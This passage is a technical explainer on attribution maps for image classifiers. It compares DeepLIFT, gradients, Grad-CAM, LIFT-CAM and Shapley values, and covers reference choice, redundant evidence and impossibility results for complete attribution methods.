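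### When DeepLIFT equals gradient times input

The improvement disappears if the network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, its layers have no biases, and the reference is all zeros. Rescale then equals gradient times input. This follows from results in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). The paper proved that Rescale is the difference between input and reference multiplied by a modified gradient, in which Δy/Δx replaces the slope of each nonlinear function.

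Without biases, a reference of zeros produces zero at every hidden unit. The Rescale multiplier of a ReLU with input z is then z/z = 1 if z is positive and 0/z = 0 if z is negative, which is the same as its gradient. If the −1 is removed from the first unit above, 2a − b and the output each go from 0 to 4, and both methods give 6 and −2.

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, state the result too broadly, requiring only a zero reference and a function that passes through the origin. The unit with the bias of −1 meets both conditions, but the two methods give different values for it. The same is true of tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through the origin. At an input of 2, its gradient is about 0.07 and its Rescale multiplier is about 0.48.

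Most image classifiers have biases, so exact equality is rare. A partial version of it is common, though, and follows from the Rescale rule alone. Call a ReLU "on" if its input is positive and "off" if it is negative:

| On the reference | On the image | Gradient | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| On | Off | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |

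DeepLIFT therefore differs from the gradient only at units that switch on or off between the reference and the image.

DeepLIFT's contributions can still jump when a unit switches on, if the unit's input on the reference is zero. For example, ReLU(a − b) has no bias and responds when one pixel is brighter than its neighbour. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 5.01), the output and both contributions are 0. If the input changes to (5.01, 5), the output is only 0.01, but the contributions are 5.01 and −5. These sum correctly to 0.01, but an invisible change in brightness has put a strongly positive pixel next to a strongly negative one in the map. A bias of −1 would prevent this, because the multiplier would then grow gradually from zero as the unit switched on.

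To test how much this matters in practice, Ancona and colleagues also set random groups of pixels to zero and checked whether the change in the class score matched the sum of those pixels' attributions. On Inception V3, a deep network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods they tried, including DeepLIFT, were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. They blame these wrong signs for the fine-grained noise in the maps. As with the deletion test, some of the mismatch may come from the unfamiliar images the test creates.

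### Where the specks come from

#### A score for every pixel and colour

DeepLIFT gives each pixel of a colour photograph three scores, one per colour. Ancona and colleagues added these to draw the map, so a pixel scoring 3 for red, −2 for green and −0.5 for blue gets 0.5. Adding the scores keeps the total correct, whereas taking the largest of the three, as Simonyan and colleagues did for gradients, would not.

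A single pixel rarely means much on its own. The network responds to patterns such as an edge or a patch of fur, and DeepLIFT has to divide the credit for each pattern among dozens of pixels. Occlusion has the same problem when the occluded patches are small. In Ancona and colleagues' example, the occlusion map picked out the main subject only when they used larger patches. DeepLIFT's use of finite differences doesn't solve this, because the method still scores each pixel separately.

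The photograph also adds detail. Each score is a multiplier times the difference between the pixel and the reference, so the photograph's texture appears in the map even where the multipliers are smooth. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, and that nobody knows how much of this sharpness comes from the image.

#### Positive and negative terms side by side

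Many filters in the first layer detect edges by giving positive weights to the pixels on one side and negative weights to those on the other. Suppose a filter subtracts a pixel with value 0.5 from its neighbour with value 0.8. With a black reference and no bias, the pixels contribute −0.5 and 0.8 to the filter's response, which is 0.3. The network uses the contrast between the two pixels, but the map shows one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it.

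Filters overlap, so each pixel's score adds up contributions from many filter positions, which partly cancel. Neighbouring pixels are multiplied by different weights, so their scores can easily have opposite signs. DeepLIFT's Linear rule uses the same weights as the gradient, so it does not reduce this effect. Blurring the map would remove many of the specks, but also some detail.

#### Gradients that resemble noise

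In deep networks, the gradient can also change erratically from one input to another. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with a single input, a single output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

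Their explanation is that a gradient adds up the effects of every network path whose units are all on. In their model, an input turns on half of the units in each layer, and only half of those are also on for a second input. The fraction of paths that two inputs share therefore halves with every layer, and so does the correlation between their gradients, which falls to 1/1,024 after ten layers.

The problem is much milder in ResNets, which add each block's input to its output and so give the signal a direct route through the network. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how strongly the network scales down each block's output. They saw the same contrast between plain networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

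This is weaker evidence about heat maps than it may appear, because Balduzzi and colleagues studied networks with random weights, before any training, and expect the problem to lessen as a network learns. They also compared gradients for different inputs, not for neighbouring pixels of one photograph. Their result supports the idea that a gradient map depends partly on incidental details of the pixel values, so that a slightly different photograph could give a different map, but it does not prove that this dependence makes a map speckled.

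Finite differences should help most here. When a small change in the photograph switches a unit on, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while the Rescale multiplier usually changes gradually. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that, within a single layer, Rescale gives the same result as Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Averages do not follow the chain rule exactly, so the methods can differ over a whole network, although Ancona and colleagues found that the two sets of scores usually agreed closely. Both methods still gave noisy maps on Inception V3, so this averaging is not enough to remove the scatter.

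#### Pooling and strides

When DeepLIFT passes credit back through a max-pooling layer, the usual software assigns all of it to the cell with the largest value in each block. In a 2 by 2 block, the other three cells get nothing, even if their values were nearly as high. The convolutional layers below spread the credit out again, but unevenly.

DeepLIFT can make this worse, because the cell with the largest value may differ between the image and the reference. Suppose two cells have values 5 and 4 on the image, and 1 and 3 on the reference. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, a difference of 2. The usual procedure gives the first cell a multiplier of 1. That cell rose from 1 to 5, so its contribution is 4, and the contributions no longer add up to the difference in the output.

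Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle max pooling, and software packages handle it differently. Koenen and Wright's package has an option to treat max pooling as average pooling during the backward pass, which shares the credit among all the cells in the pooling window. They also compared packages using DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. Their results largely matched those of the Captum package but differed from those of the SHAP package, mainly because of max pooling. Two people can therefore get different DeepLIFT maps from the same network if they use different packages.

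Some networks shrink their grids with strides instead, moving the filter several pixels at a time. A 3 by 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times. Pixels with more connections to the next layer can receive more credit, positive or negative, which may leave a regular grid pattern on the map. The pattern comes from the layout of the filters, so it affects both gradients and DeepLIFT.

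### How the reference shapes the map

A pixel that has the same value in the image and the reference always scores zero, because DeepLIFT multiplies the difference between the two values. If the reference is black, the darkest fur in a photograph of a black cat on snow therefore scores zero. DeepLIFT divides the whole difference in the classifier's output among the snow, the eyes and the lighter hairs, even if the classifier recognised the cat by its dark outline.

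*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes the reference as a typical, uninformative background value. Such a value is easy to find for handwritten digits, where Shrikumar and colleagues used the empty background. Photographs have no such value, since a black pixel may be part of a shadow, a tyre or a cat. Ancona and colleagues point out that any reference has to be a possible input, so a pixel that has the reference value looks the same as a missing one.

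The colour of an all-zero reference depends on how the software scales brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is black, but Ancona and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1, which makes zero a medium grey. In one of their examples, the Integrated Gradients map of a handwritten 0 gives high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. With the more obvious choice of the background colour as the reference, those pixels would have scored exactly zero. The empty space is reasonable evidence for a 0, and removing the pixels that this map ranked highest substantially lowered the network's output score, so the grey reference picked up evidence that the background colour would have missed.

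A row of six pixels crossing from a black area into a white one, with brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, shows how other choices behave. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

| Reference | Differences from reference |
|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 |
| Blurred copy | 0, 0, −3, 3, 0, 0 |
| Black and white, averaged | −4.5, −4.5, −4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |

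If all the multipliers were 1, these differences would be the scores. The black reference leaves out the dark half. The blurred copy leaves out both flat areas and puts a negative score next to a positive one at the edge, so it may be a poor choice for a class that the network recognises by a broad area of colour. Averaging the scores for a black and a white reference means that every pixel can contribute.

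Koenen and Wright call the background colour and a blurred copy of the image reasonable references, but they did not test them. They say that averaging over many references, as DeepSHAP does, makes the result depend less on any single choice. The scores then explain how the image's output differs from the average output for those references. Averaging takes longer (their package uses up to 100 references by default), and the user has to supply suitable images. It may also smooth out multipliers that vary with the reference, but it cannot remove scatter that appears with every reference.

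Recent work outside image classification has looked for references that could occur in reality. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas et al., 2026) studies classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic records. An all-zero record can describe impossible traffic, such as traffic with no protocol. The paper instead uses a real training record close to the classifier's decision threshold as the reference, so the scores explain which features moved a record away from that threshold.

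They judged faithfulness by replacing the highest-scored features with average values and correlating the scores with the effect on the output. Averaged over four datasets, DeepLIFT's correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 with the new reference, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43, so DeepLIFT came out ahead only with the new reference. They also tested stability by altering the records to fool the classifier and then repairing any impossible values. DeepLIFT with the new reference gave the most stable scores of the eight set-ups tested, but their average similarity to the original scores was still only 0.452, where 1 would mean the same pattern. A borderline photograph could serve as the reference for an image classifier, but its own objects and edges would show up in the map, which is less of a problem with a table of traffic data.

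### LIFT-CAM: DeepLIFT on feature maps

Another way to avoid the scatter is to stop before the pixels. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, present LIFT-CAM, which applies DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule from the class score back to the last convolutional layer, using zeros as the reference for every feature map. It adds up the contributions of all the cells in feature map k to get one weight for that map:

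αₖ = Σᵢⱼ C(Aₖ(i, j) → score)

The rest of the method works like Grad-CAM but uses these weights instead of the averaged gradients. The weights add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the score with all the feature maps set to zero. Jung and Oh chose them because they quickly approximate Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors.

The maps are both smooth and coarse because they come from a small grid. LIFT-CAM also keeps Grad-CAM's problem of using one weight for a whole feature map. On the strip of four cells used earlier to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, the feature map is 4, 4, 0, 0 and only the first cell affects the score. If the rest of the network is linear, DeepLIFT correctly gives the cells contributions of 4, 0, 0, 0. LIFT-CAM adds these up to get a weight of 4 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, giving 16, 16, 0, 0,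 so the second cell is again as bright as the first. Drawing the contributions directly would have highlighted only the first cell.

LIFT-CAM also counts the strength of a feature map twice. On a standard ResNet, the weight it gives a feature map already includes that map's average response, and it then multiplies the weight by the map's responses. If two feature maps have equal weights in the final layer but one responds four times as strongly, that one has 16 times the influence on the LIFT-CAM map, compared with four times in plain CAM. LIFT-CAM's weights may be good estimates of how much each feature map matters overall, but the finished map no longer divides the score among the cells.

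Jung and Oh nevertheless report better results for LIFT-CAM than for Grad-CAM. The table shows their figures for VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ablation-CAM zeroes one feature map at a time and measures how far the score falls, so it needs a separate run of the network for each map, whereas LIFT-CAM needs a single backward pass.

| | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | LIFT-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability when mainly the highlighted area remains (lower is better) | 31.89% | 29.41% | 29.15% |
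| Drop in probability when the highlighted area is dimmed (higher is better) | 30.60% | 32.52% | 32.95% |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.0891 | 0.0873 | 0.0866 |
| Share of the map's total value inside the object's box (higher is better) | 47.76% | 51.87% | 52.43% |

The advantage was larger on PASCAL VOC, where the first measure was 30.73% for Grad-CAM and 17.15% for LIFT-CAM, although Grad-CAM++ nearly matched LIFT-CAM at 17.20%. On COCO, another photograph collection, Ablation-CAM did slightly better than LIFT-CAM on the second measure.

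Jung and Oh acknowledge that the first two measures favour maps with high values overall, since such maps preserve or dim more of the photograph. The deletion test is fairer because it uses only the ranking of the pixels, and on this test LIFT-CAM improves on Grad-CAM by about 3%. They compared LIFT-CAM only with other CAM methods, not with pixel-level DeepLIFT maps, so it is still unknown how much faithfulness a user gains or loses by replacing a scattered DeepLIFT map with a coarse CAM map.

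## How credit is divided when several parts of an input carry the same evidence

A classifier may still label a photograph of a flock "sheep" after any one animal is removed, and may also give that label when only that animal is left. An attribution method has to summarize both facts in a single score, and Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do this differently. Networks with only two inputs are enough to show the difference.

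### When either part is enough

The toy network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to criticise occlusion computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when at least one input is 1. When both are 1, occlusion and the gradient give each input a score of zero.

Grad-CAM fails in the same way. Suppose a and b are the two cells of a small feature map. Both gradients are zero, so their average is zero, and the map is blank even though the class score is at its maximum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this problem gradient saturation in *A-FMI* and point out that Grad-CAM inherits it. Their example is a network with one input, F(x) = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − x)). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

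DeepLIFT does better here. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale rule divides the second change by the first, which gives a multiplier of 0.5. The signs cancel because each input has a weight of −1 in the sum and the ReLU has a weight of −1 in the output. Each input therefore contributes 0.5, and together they account for the whole rise in the output.

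Whether saturation affects Grad-CAM depends on the layers after the last feature maps. In a standard ResNet, the class score is a weighted sum of the cells in those maps, so it can't level off after that point. If ten sheep produce equally strong responses there, each adds the same amount to the score and Grad-CAM marks all ten, even if one would have been enough for the label. VGG has ReLUs in its fully connected layers, so saturation is possible. A blank map is unlikely, because some of the thousands of units in those layers will usually still respond to changes in the feature maps, but a feature map whose effect on the score has leveled off may get too little weight.

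Zhang and colleagues' method, A-FMI, replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with multipliers like those of DeepLIFT. It runs a reference image through the network, averages the multipliers over each feature map, and multiplies this average by the difference between the map's responses to the input image and to the reference. In the two-cell example, the average multiplier is 0.5 and both cells get 0.5. They tested the method on VGG19 and ResNet50. On ResNet50, the multipliers at the last layer equal the gradients because everything after it is linear, so using multipliers there does not correct for saturation. Any advantage over Grad-CAM at that layer must come from subtracting the reference responses or leaving out the final ReLU.

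Saturation can also come from the choice of output to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With both inputs at 0, the output is 0.5. If one input is 50 and the other 0, the output is almost 1, and DeepLIFT gives the first input a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, and each gets 0.25. The first input has doubled, but its score has halved. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum before the sigmoid, which corresponds to the class score. This avoids saturation in the last step but not inside the network.

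### How copies dilute the credit

The first example extends to any number of copies. With n inputs, all equal to 1, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − … − xₙ)

The sum inside the ReLU now falls from 1 to 1 − n, a change of −n, while the ReLU's output still falls by 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/n, and each input gets 1/n of the credit. In a flock of ten sheep, each sheep would get a tenth.

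A cue that is sufficient on its own can therefore get the same score as a weak one. Suppose the network with ten copies also has an eleventh input, c, which adds 0.1 to the output. When every input is on, the output is 1.1.

| Input | Output if it is the only one on | Fall in output if it alone is removed | DeepLIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten copies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

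DeepLIFT gives all eleven inputs the same score, although their effects differ greatly. Any one of the copies could produce nearly the whole output alone, but removing one changes nothing. Input c can never add much to the output, but removing it always lowers the output.

On a photograph, this dilution makes the map diffuse. Adding up the scores over the whole flock still gives the flock's full contribution, so the map is not wrong. But the user has to know which pixels belong together, and few people can add up scores by eye when they are shown as colours.

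Shrikumar and colleagues saw dilution in a simulation with DNA. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. They then trained a network to detect whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif, or both. DeepLIFT's scores for the TAL1 motifs formed tiers, which they attributed to the method dividing importance among the TAL1 motifs when a sequence had several. Someone comparing scores between sequences might conclude that the network had recognised a lone motif more strongly than a repeated one, even if the two were identical.

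### When the network needs both parts

Rescale's weakness appears when two inputs have to work together. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that returns the smaller of its two inputs:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

At a = 3 and b = 2, with a reference of (0, 0), the output a − ReLU(a − b) is 2. Setting either input to 0 would reduce it to 0. The difference a − b and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1. Input a contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and input b contributes 2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. Gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to one input.

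Rescale goes wrong because it gives b a fixed effect of −2 on the ReLU, when b has an effect only by cancelling a. If a were 0, the ReLU would output 0 whether b was 0 or 2.

The RevealCancel rule takes account of this dependence. At each nonlinear unit, it separates the changes that push the unit's input up from those that push it down. It then measures the effect of each group both before and after adding the other, and takes the average. If f is the unit's function, x⁰ its input on the reference, and Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ the total upward and downward changes, the positive group's effect is

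Δy⁺ = ½ · [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ · [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

The formula for the negative group is the same with the plus and minus signs exchanged. In the example, a pushes the ReLU's input up by 3 and b pushes it down by 2:

| | Effect of a on the ReLU | Effect of b on the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a first, then b | +3 | −2 |
| Adding b first, then a | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | −1 |

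The network subtracts the ReLU from a, so a gets 3 − 2 = 1 and b gets 0 + 1 = 1.

The DNA simulation included a task of this kind, because the network had to find both motifs to answer "both present". Shrikumar and colleagues looked at clear TAL1 motifs in sequences that contained both motifs. With Rescale in every layer, DeepLIFT sometimes gave the TAL1 motifs a score of zero or less, even though the answer depended on them. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had the same problem. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected it for DeepLIFT.

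RevealCancel can also assign credit through a unit that does not respond. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a − b − 1), the reference is (0, 0), and both inputs equal 3. The unit outputs 0 on both the reference and the input, so Rescale assigns both inputs a score of 0. RevealCancel assigns 1 to a and −1 to b, because a would have activated the unit if b had stayed at 0. These scores are useful if b suppressed a real response. If the unit was silent because it had picked up only noise, the scores are noise too, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues kept Rescale in the convolutional layers of the DNA network.

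### Necessary, sufficient or a fair share

RevealCancel's averaging is a special case of the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, which here are the parts of the input. The calculation starts with every part at its reference value, switches the parts to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. When either of two parts is enough to produce the full increase of 1, the one switched first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each part's value is 0.5. In the min example, the input switched first has no effect and the other raises the output by 2, so each input's value is 1.

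This is only one possible meaning of "important". A part is necessary if the output falls when that part alone is removed. It is sufficient if it produces the output with everything else at the reference. The Shapley value gives each part a fair share of the total. The table compares these meanings with the scores from several methods, treating a and b as the two cells of one feature map for Grad-CAM.

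| | Either is enough, at (1, 1) | Both have to be present, at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: fall in output when removed | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Sufficient: output from the part alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Fair share: Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Grad-CAM, before rescaling | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
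| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Necessity and sufficiency lead to opposite conclusions in both cases. With only two parts, each part's Shapley value is the average of its necessity and sufficiency scores, because the part is added first in one order and last in the other.

Occlusion measures necessity directly, while the gradient measures it only for tiny changes. Grad-CAM is closest to the gradient's local measure, but its averaging blurs the result. In the min example, the gradients are 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and their average of 0.5 gives both cells a positive value. This is better than giving *a* no credit, but it is an accident of the averaging. Grad-CAM also ranks *a* higher than *b*, although a small change in *a* would have no effect.

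DeepLIFT comes closest to dividing credit fairly. With the RevealCancel rule, it matches the Shapley values in both examples, but it does not match them in general. For ReLU(2a + b − 2) with both inputs at 1, neither input alone produces any output and together they produce 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Both of DeepLIFT's rules give a two thirds and b one third, because they divide credit among inputs whose contributions have the same sign in proportion to the size of each contribution. Exact Shapley values are rarely practical for images. For the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, they could require computing the output for about 560 trillion combinations of cells.

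All three readings agree if the output is a sum of separate effects, because each part then adds the same amount whatever else is present. The cells in the last layer of a standard ResNet contribute to the output in this way. The readings disagree again for regions of the photograph, because these influence the cells through many nonlinear layers.

Even exact Shapley values don't always distinguish inputs that are each enough alone from inputs that are both needed. At a = b = 1, the output of min(a, b) is 1 and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, although both inputs are needed. The inputs get the same values for max(a, b), where either one is enough. A heatmap of these values would therefore look the same in both cases.

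### Two sufficient patches in a real classifier

A trained classifier may behave differently from a toy network, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested the "either is enough" case on a network trained on ImageNet in *Do Explanations Explain?*. They added two patches to an image of random noise. Keeping the network fixed, they adjusted the patches' pixels until either patch alone gave the same output for a chosen class as both together. Since the patches contributed equally, the researchers expected a good method to give both the same credit.

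For each image, the scores inside each of the two patches are summed. The metric is the correlation between these two sums across images, and a higher value counts as better.

| Method | Correlation between the two patches |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 |

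DeepSHAP is the method in the test closest to DeepLIFT. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. It usually selects one patch, because keeping the second would only make the region larger. Khakzar and colleagues expected this from the way the method works. The method is reasonable for finding what is sufficient for the prediction but poor for deciding how to divide credit between the patches.

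Guided Backpropagation has the highest correlation, but this result is probably misleading. In a companion experiment, one of the two patches had no effect on the output being explained, whether or not the other patch was present. On a measure of the credit given to this patch, where 0 is ideal, Grad-CAM scored 0.135, Guided Backpropagation 0.704 and DeepSHAP 1.03. A method that highlights everything will also highlight two redundant patches, and Khakzar and colleagues warn against interpreting such a result as fair sharing. Grad-CAM's result is more credible because it gave little credit to the patch that had no effect.

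The correlation is also an indirect measure of equal credit. It would be 1 for a method that always gave the first patch exactly twice as much credit as the second, as long as the totals varied between images, and −1 for a method that always divided a fixed total, if the split varied even slightly around one half. The average share of each patch would have been a better test. Still, Khakzar and colleagues report that most methods, apart from those that search for a small sufficient region, highlighted both patches. Grad-CAM therefore does not always produce a blank map when a second patch adds nothing to the output.

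### Whether duplicates deserve equal scores

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter requirement for data tables and sensor readings, where two columns may contain the same information. One of their four axioms for reliable explanations is that as two features become copies of each other, such as height in inches and height in centimetres, their scores should become consistent with those for a single merged feature. In their analysis of DeepLIFT, they take this to mean that the copies should get equal scores.

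They prove that DeepLIFT does not satisfy this axiom in general, using the model

y = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives inputs x₁ and x₂ the scores w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. If the weights are 3 and 1 and both inputs are 2, the scores are 6 and 2, so the first input gets three times as much credit as the second even though the inputs are identical.

This is probably not a fault, because the model does treat the two inputs differently. The output would drop by 6 if x₁ alone fell to zero, and by 2 if x₂ alone did. Since the model is a plain sum, necessity, sufficiency and the Shapley value all give 6 and 2. Equal scores of 4 would hide how much the output would change if one sensor failed while the other kept working.

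The axiom has some justification, however. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model with weights of 3 and 1 gives the same outputs as one with weights of 2 and 2. Chance may determine which of the two a training run produces, and the difference is of no use to someone who wants to know how much height matters. Adding the copies' scores solves this user's problem, since the sum is 8 for both models. Sengupta and colleagues formally define a merged explanation as one that discards the duplicate's score instead of adding it. This definition suits DeepLIFT badly, because DeepLIFT's scores are shares of a total.

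Experiments suggest that very unequal scores for identical inputs may be uncommon. When one sensor channel in human movement data was duplicated, DeepLIFT gave the original a score of 0.38 and the copy 0.36, while Integrated Gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40. One likely reason is that identical inputs receive identical weight updates during training, so their weights differ only by their random starting values.

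DeepLIFT does less well on Sengupta and colleagues' main redundancy score, which runs from 0 to 1. It scores about 0.5 on three datasets, of brain signals, human movement and electricity demand, and Integrated Gradients scores almost the same. MCIR, a method they had developed earlier, gets a perfect 1. They state that this follows from how MCIR is built, so it isn't an experimental finding. They also acknowledge that an explanation that never changes would get a perfect score while giving the user no information.

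MCIR scores a feature by the information it adds to what its most correlated neighbours already provide. A feature with an exact copy among those neighbours adds nothing, so its score is zero. Two copies of a decisive feature can therefore both score zero, and occlusion gives the same result when either input is enough on its own. MCIR measures something close to necessity instead of dividing the credit, so the user can't see the shared evidence in the scores.

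The axiom also fits photographs only loosely. Two sheep may be interchangeable in one image, but the pixels they occupy are not copies of each other in other images. Neighbouring pixels fit the axiom better because they usually have similar values. Zhang and colleagues argue that this similarity makes pixels poor units to score, because small changes in redundant features can greatly alter their scores. They prefer whole feature maps, which earlier studies found to be only weakly correlated. This reduces redundancy among the scored units, but the photograph still contains several similar animals, and one feature map may respond to all of them.

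### Listing sufficient regions instead of drawing one map

Another option is to list the minimal sets of parts that are sufficient for the output, instead of dividing credit among the parts. For the network in which either input is enough, the list is {a} and {b}. For min(a, b), the only entry is {a, b}. The list therefore distinguishes two cases in which fair shares assign the same credit.

Carter and colleagues developed a way to find such sets, which they call sufficient input subsets. The procedure masks the pixels one by one, each time choosing the one whose masking lowers the classifier's confidence least. It then restores them in reverse order until the confidence passes a chosen threshold. The restored pixels form one sufficient set. The procedure then masks that set and searches the remaining pixels for another.

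*Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter et al., 2021) applied this idea to photographs. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could not make out anything meaningful in the rest. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases like this, where a classifier treats pixels that look like nonsense to a person as strong evidence for a class. They found that these small sets of pixels were enough on their own to reach high accuracy on test images, so the patterns are real regularities in the dataset and not just a result of masking images until they no longer resemble the training data. A list of sufficient sets can therefore be faithful and still be as hard to read as a scattered DeepLIFT map.

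In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, also from 2021, Shitole and colleagues used larger regions, which people can recognise. They searched for small combinations of image patches that kept the classifier's confidence close to its original level, and found that many photographs had several. Since a long list would overwhelm users, they arranged the combinations in a diagram called a structured attention graph. Each node shows the photograph with only some patches visible, and the classifier's confidence for that version. Each step down the graph removes more patches, so a reader can see which removals lower the confidence and which ones another region makes up for.

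In their user study, participants compared versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and judged how the classifier would respond to each. Those who had the graphs answered significantly more accurately than those who had ordinary heat maps. The task suits the graphs, which show the effect of removing combinations of patches, whereas a heat map has only one value per location. The result is good evidence that people can use this extra information, but not that the graphs would help with other tasks, such as deciding whether to trust a classification.

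### What scores that add up cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on what anyone can infer from a single set of scores if the method is complete and linear, however the method divides credit. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The result also requires models flexible enough to behave in many different ways near the input, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

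Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for answering common questions about the model, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. Three networks with one input illustrate the reason. Each has an output of 0 at the reference, x = 0, and an output of 1 at x = 2:

| Network | Complete score for x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
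|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | None |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Output falls |

With a single input, completeness alone requires the score to equal the change in the output. The score of 1 is correct for the whole step from the reference to the input, but it doesn't show how the output would respond if the input changed further. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model may be a sum of one-input functions.

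DeepLIFT is complete by design, but its linearity is less clear. If the outputs of two separate networks are summed, their DeepLIFT scores add up, as linearity requires. But the theorem defines linearity for functions, and DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how a network computes its function. For example, the networks 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a) − b) give the same output for all non-negative inputs. At a = 2 and b = 1, however, the Rescale rule gives a and b scores of 2/3 and 1/3 in the first network, and 1/2 each in the second.

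DeepLIFT therefore doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly, but it still gives x the same score of 1 in all three networks in the table, because that result requires only completeness. The same problem arises in any network that processes its inputs in separate branches and adds the results. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete because it averages gradients, discards negative values and rescales the map. But this doesn't make its maps more informative, as the blank map for two sufficient cells shows.

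The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a flexible class, so it leaves open whether real networks are regular enough for the scores to be a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. A user can test whether one sheep is enough for the label "sheep" by covering the others and running the classifier, and whether it is necessary by covering only that sheep. The usual caution about occlusion applies, but these two runs separate necessity from sufficiency, which a single score per sheep cannot do.

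## What happens with similar classes and similar images

Grad-CAM can produce nearly the same map of a photograph for two bird species, while DeepLIFT can produce very different maps of two photographs that look identical to a person. The maps seem to change too little in the first case and too much in the second. Whether either is a fault depends on what the classifier computes and what the user wants to learn from the map.

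### Why two species get the same map

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, computed Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak. The maps for the correct class and for "Grandala" were almost identical. The two species have similar blue bodies and differ mainly in wing colour.

The similarity comes from the classifier's last layer. When a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to its classifier weight for the chosen class. For a given photograph, the feature maps are the same for every class, so two Grad-CAM maps can differ only because of the weights. If every weight for "Grandala" were 0.9 times the matching weight for "Blue Grosbeak", every cell in the Grandala map would have 0.9 times the value. Rescaling both maps to a maximum of 1 would then make them identical.

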